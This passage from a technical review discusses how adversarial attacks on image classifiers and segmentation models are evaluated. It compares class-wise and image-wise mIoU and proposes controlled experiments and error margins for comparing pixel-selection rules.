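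The rankings also depend on the goal. In the targeted tests, L2T has the highest average success rate, 56.6%, compared with 37.7% for OPS. But on four of the five defences, OPS succeeds 36% to 49% of the time and L2T less than 3%. An attack can therefore have the highest overall average and still almost always fail on the models a particular attacker cares about.

### How segmentation scores treat small objects

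The usual mIoU adds up the pixel counts for each class over the whole dataset before dividing, so large objects dominate each class's score. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, compare it with an image-wise version, which calculates a score for each image and then averages over images. Let $TP_{cn}$ be the number of pixels in image $n$ that correctly get class $c$, and let $U_{cn}$ be the number that have class $c$ in either the model's output or the correct answer. With $C$ classes and $N$ images, the two scores are

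$$\text{class-wise} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \frac{\sum_n TP_{cn}}{\sum_n U_{cn}}, \qquad \text{image-wise} = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_n\sum_c \frac{TP_{cn}}{U_{cn}}.$$

The image-wise average presumably skips classes for which $U_{cn}$ is zero, since the fraction is then undefined.

Two hypothetical images have 1,000 pixels each. One contains a bird of 500 pixels, the other contains a bird of 20 pixels, and the rest of each image is background. Under attack, model A labels every pixel of the large bird correctly but misses the small bird. Model B labels 70% of each bird's pixels correctly and the rest of the bird as background.

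| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels labelled correctly (%) | 99.0 | 92.2 |
| Class-wise mIoU | 97.4 | 80.2 |
| Image-wise mIoU | 74.5 | 79.1 |

Model A looks far more robust by the first two measures, although the attack erased one of the two birds. The same problem would arise when comparing two attacks on one model. Loss weights that help erase small objects could look weak by class-wise mIoU but strong by image-wise mIoU.

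The real results show a similar reversal. Halmosi and colleagues ran ten white-box attacks on each PASCAL VOC image, with perturbations capped at 8/255, and kept the most damaging result. They tested a PSPNet trained entirely on SegPGD examples and the "small" robust model from Croce and colleagues.

| Measure under attack | PSPNet trained with SegPGD | Model from Croce and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
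| Pixels labelled correctly (%) | 46.15 | 70.57 |
| Class-wise mIoU | 5.88 | 32.66 |
| Image-wise mIoU | 13.31 | 12.89 |
| Image-wise mIoU without background | 3.59 | 7.51 |

The large advantage of the model from Croce and colleagues disappears in the image-wise score. Halmosi and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to protect large objects while the attack deletes small ones, and the predicted labels they show fit that explanation. But background makes up 74% of the pixels in this dataset and accounts for much of the PSPNet's image-wise score. Without the background, the model from Croce and colleagues is ahead again. It also scores 75.11 on clean images by the image-wise measure, compared with 36.10 for the PSPNet, so the attack could lower the PSPNet's score by much less.

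Two of the ten attacks in the experiment use the same optimiser and budget but different loss weights, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the weights. One uses SegPGD's weights, and the other ignores labelled pixels that the model already misclassifies. On Cityscapes with DeepLabV3, ignoring misclassified pixels worked better on the four models trained on clean images or an equal mix of clean and adversarial images. For example, it reduced image-wise mIoU to 0.79, compared with 2.43 for SegPGD's weights. On the two models trained only on adversarial images, SegPGD's weights worked slightly better, reducing mIoU to 17.74 and 25.48, compared with 18.13 and 26.23. The best weights can therefore depend on how the target model was trained.

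### An experiment that would isolate pixel choice

To isolate the effect of pixel choice, a researcher could run one strong base attack several times and change only how it picks or weights pixels. Every version would use the same surrogates, number of gradients, running time and perturbation size.

| Comparison version | What it has in common with the proposed rule | What it would mean if the rule did better |
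|---|---|---|
| No rule | Only the base attack | Some part of the rule helps |
| Random pixels | The number of pixels | The choice of pixels matters |
| Shuffled scores | The spread of high and low scores | The positions of the scores matter |
| Scores from another image | The scores and their spatial pattern | The scores need to fit the image |
| Saliency from one model | A map computed for the same image | The rule adds to what one surrogate reveals |

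Suppose transfer success is 40% without a rule, 44% with random pixels, 45% with another image's scores, 47% with one model's saliency and 48% with the proposed rule. The rule gains eight percentage points, but scores from the wrong image already gain five, and using more than one model's saliency adds only one.

The right control would depend on the operation. An agreement filter needs a control that randomly drops the same number of pixels at each step. For a patch mask, the control should shuffle whole patches rather than single pixels. For a sparse attack, the researcher should optimise the colour changes again for each set of pixels. For segmentation, the researcher could shuffle the loss weights among labelled pixels of the same class to test whether the rule does more than favour certain classes.

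The researcher should tune each version with the same number of trials and choose settings using models excluded from the final test.

The final target models should come from unrelated families. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) retested 12 attacks on 18 models from four types of network and found that the attacks' ranking changed. No single adversarial example fooled all the models. Testing every pair of surrogate and target is rarely practical. The 72 models in *Defense That Attacks* would form 5,184 pairs, so that study used a smaller set designed to separate the effects of architecture, training and model size.

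*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes choosing surrogates by how similar their internal representations of the same images are to the target's. It measures this with centred kernel alignment, which ranges from 0 to 1; most pairs of CNNs score between 0.32 and 0.57. The paper recommends more than two surrogates, preferably at least five, with some scoring above about 0.55 against the target and some below about 0.35. It doesn't test the proposal, and models with similar internal representations may still be vulnerable at different pixels. But the proposal would at least prevent a researcher from testing only similar models.

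The results also need a margin of error. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, the rule succeeds on 60 where the shuffled version fails and fails on 40 where the shuffled version succeeds. The gain is two percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly zero to four, so it could be due to chance.

That interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of images. If the gains with five different surrogates were 6, 5, −1, 4 and −2 points, the average would be 2.4 points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 7. Testing more images would hardly narrow this interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of surrogate.
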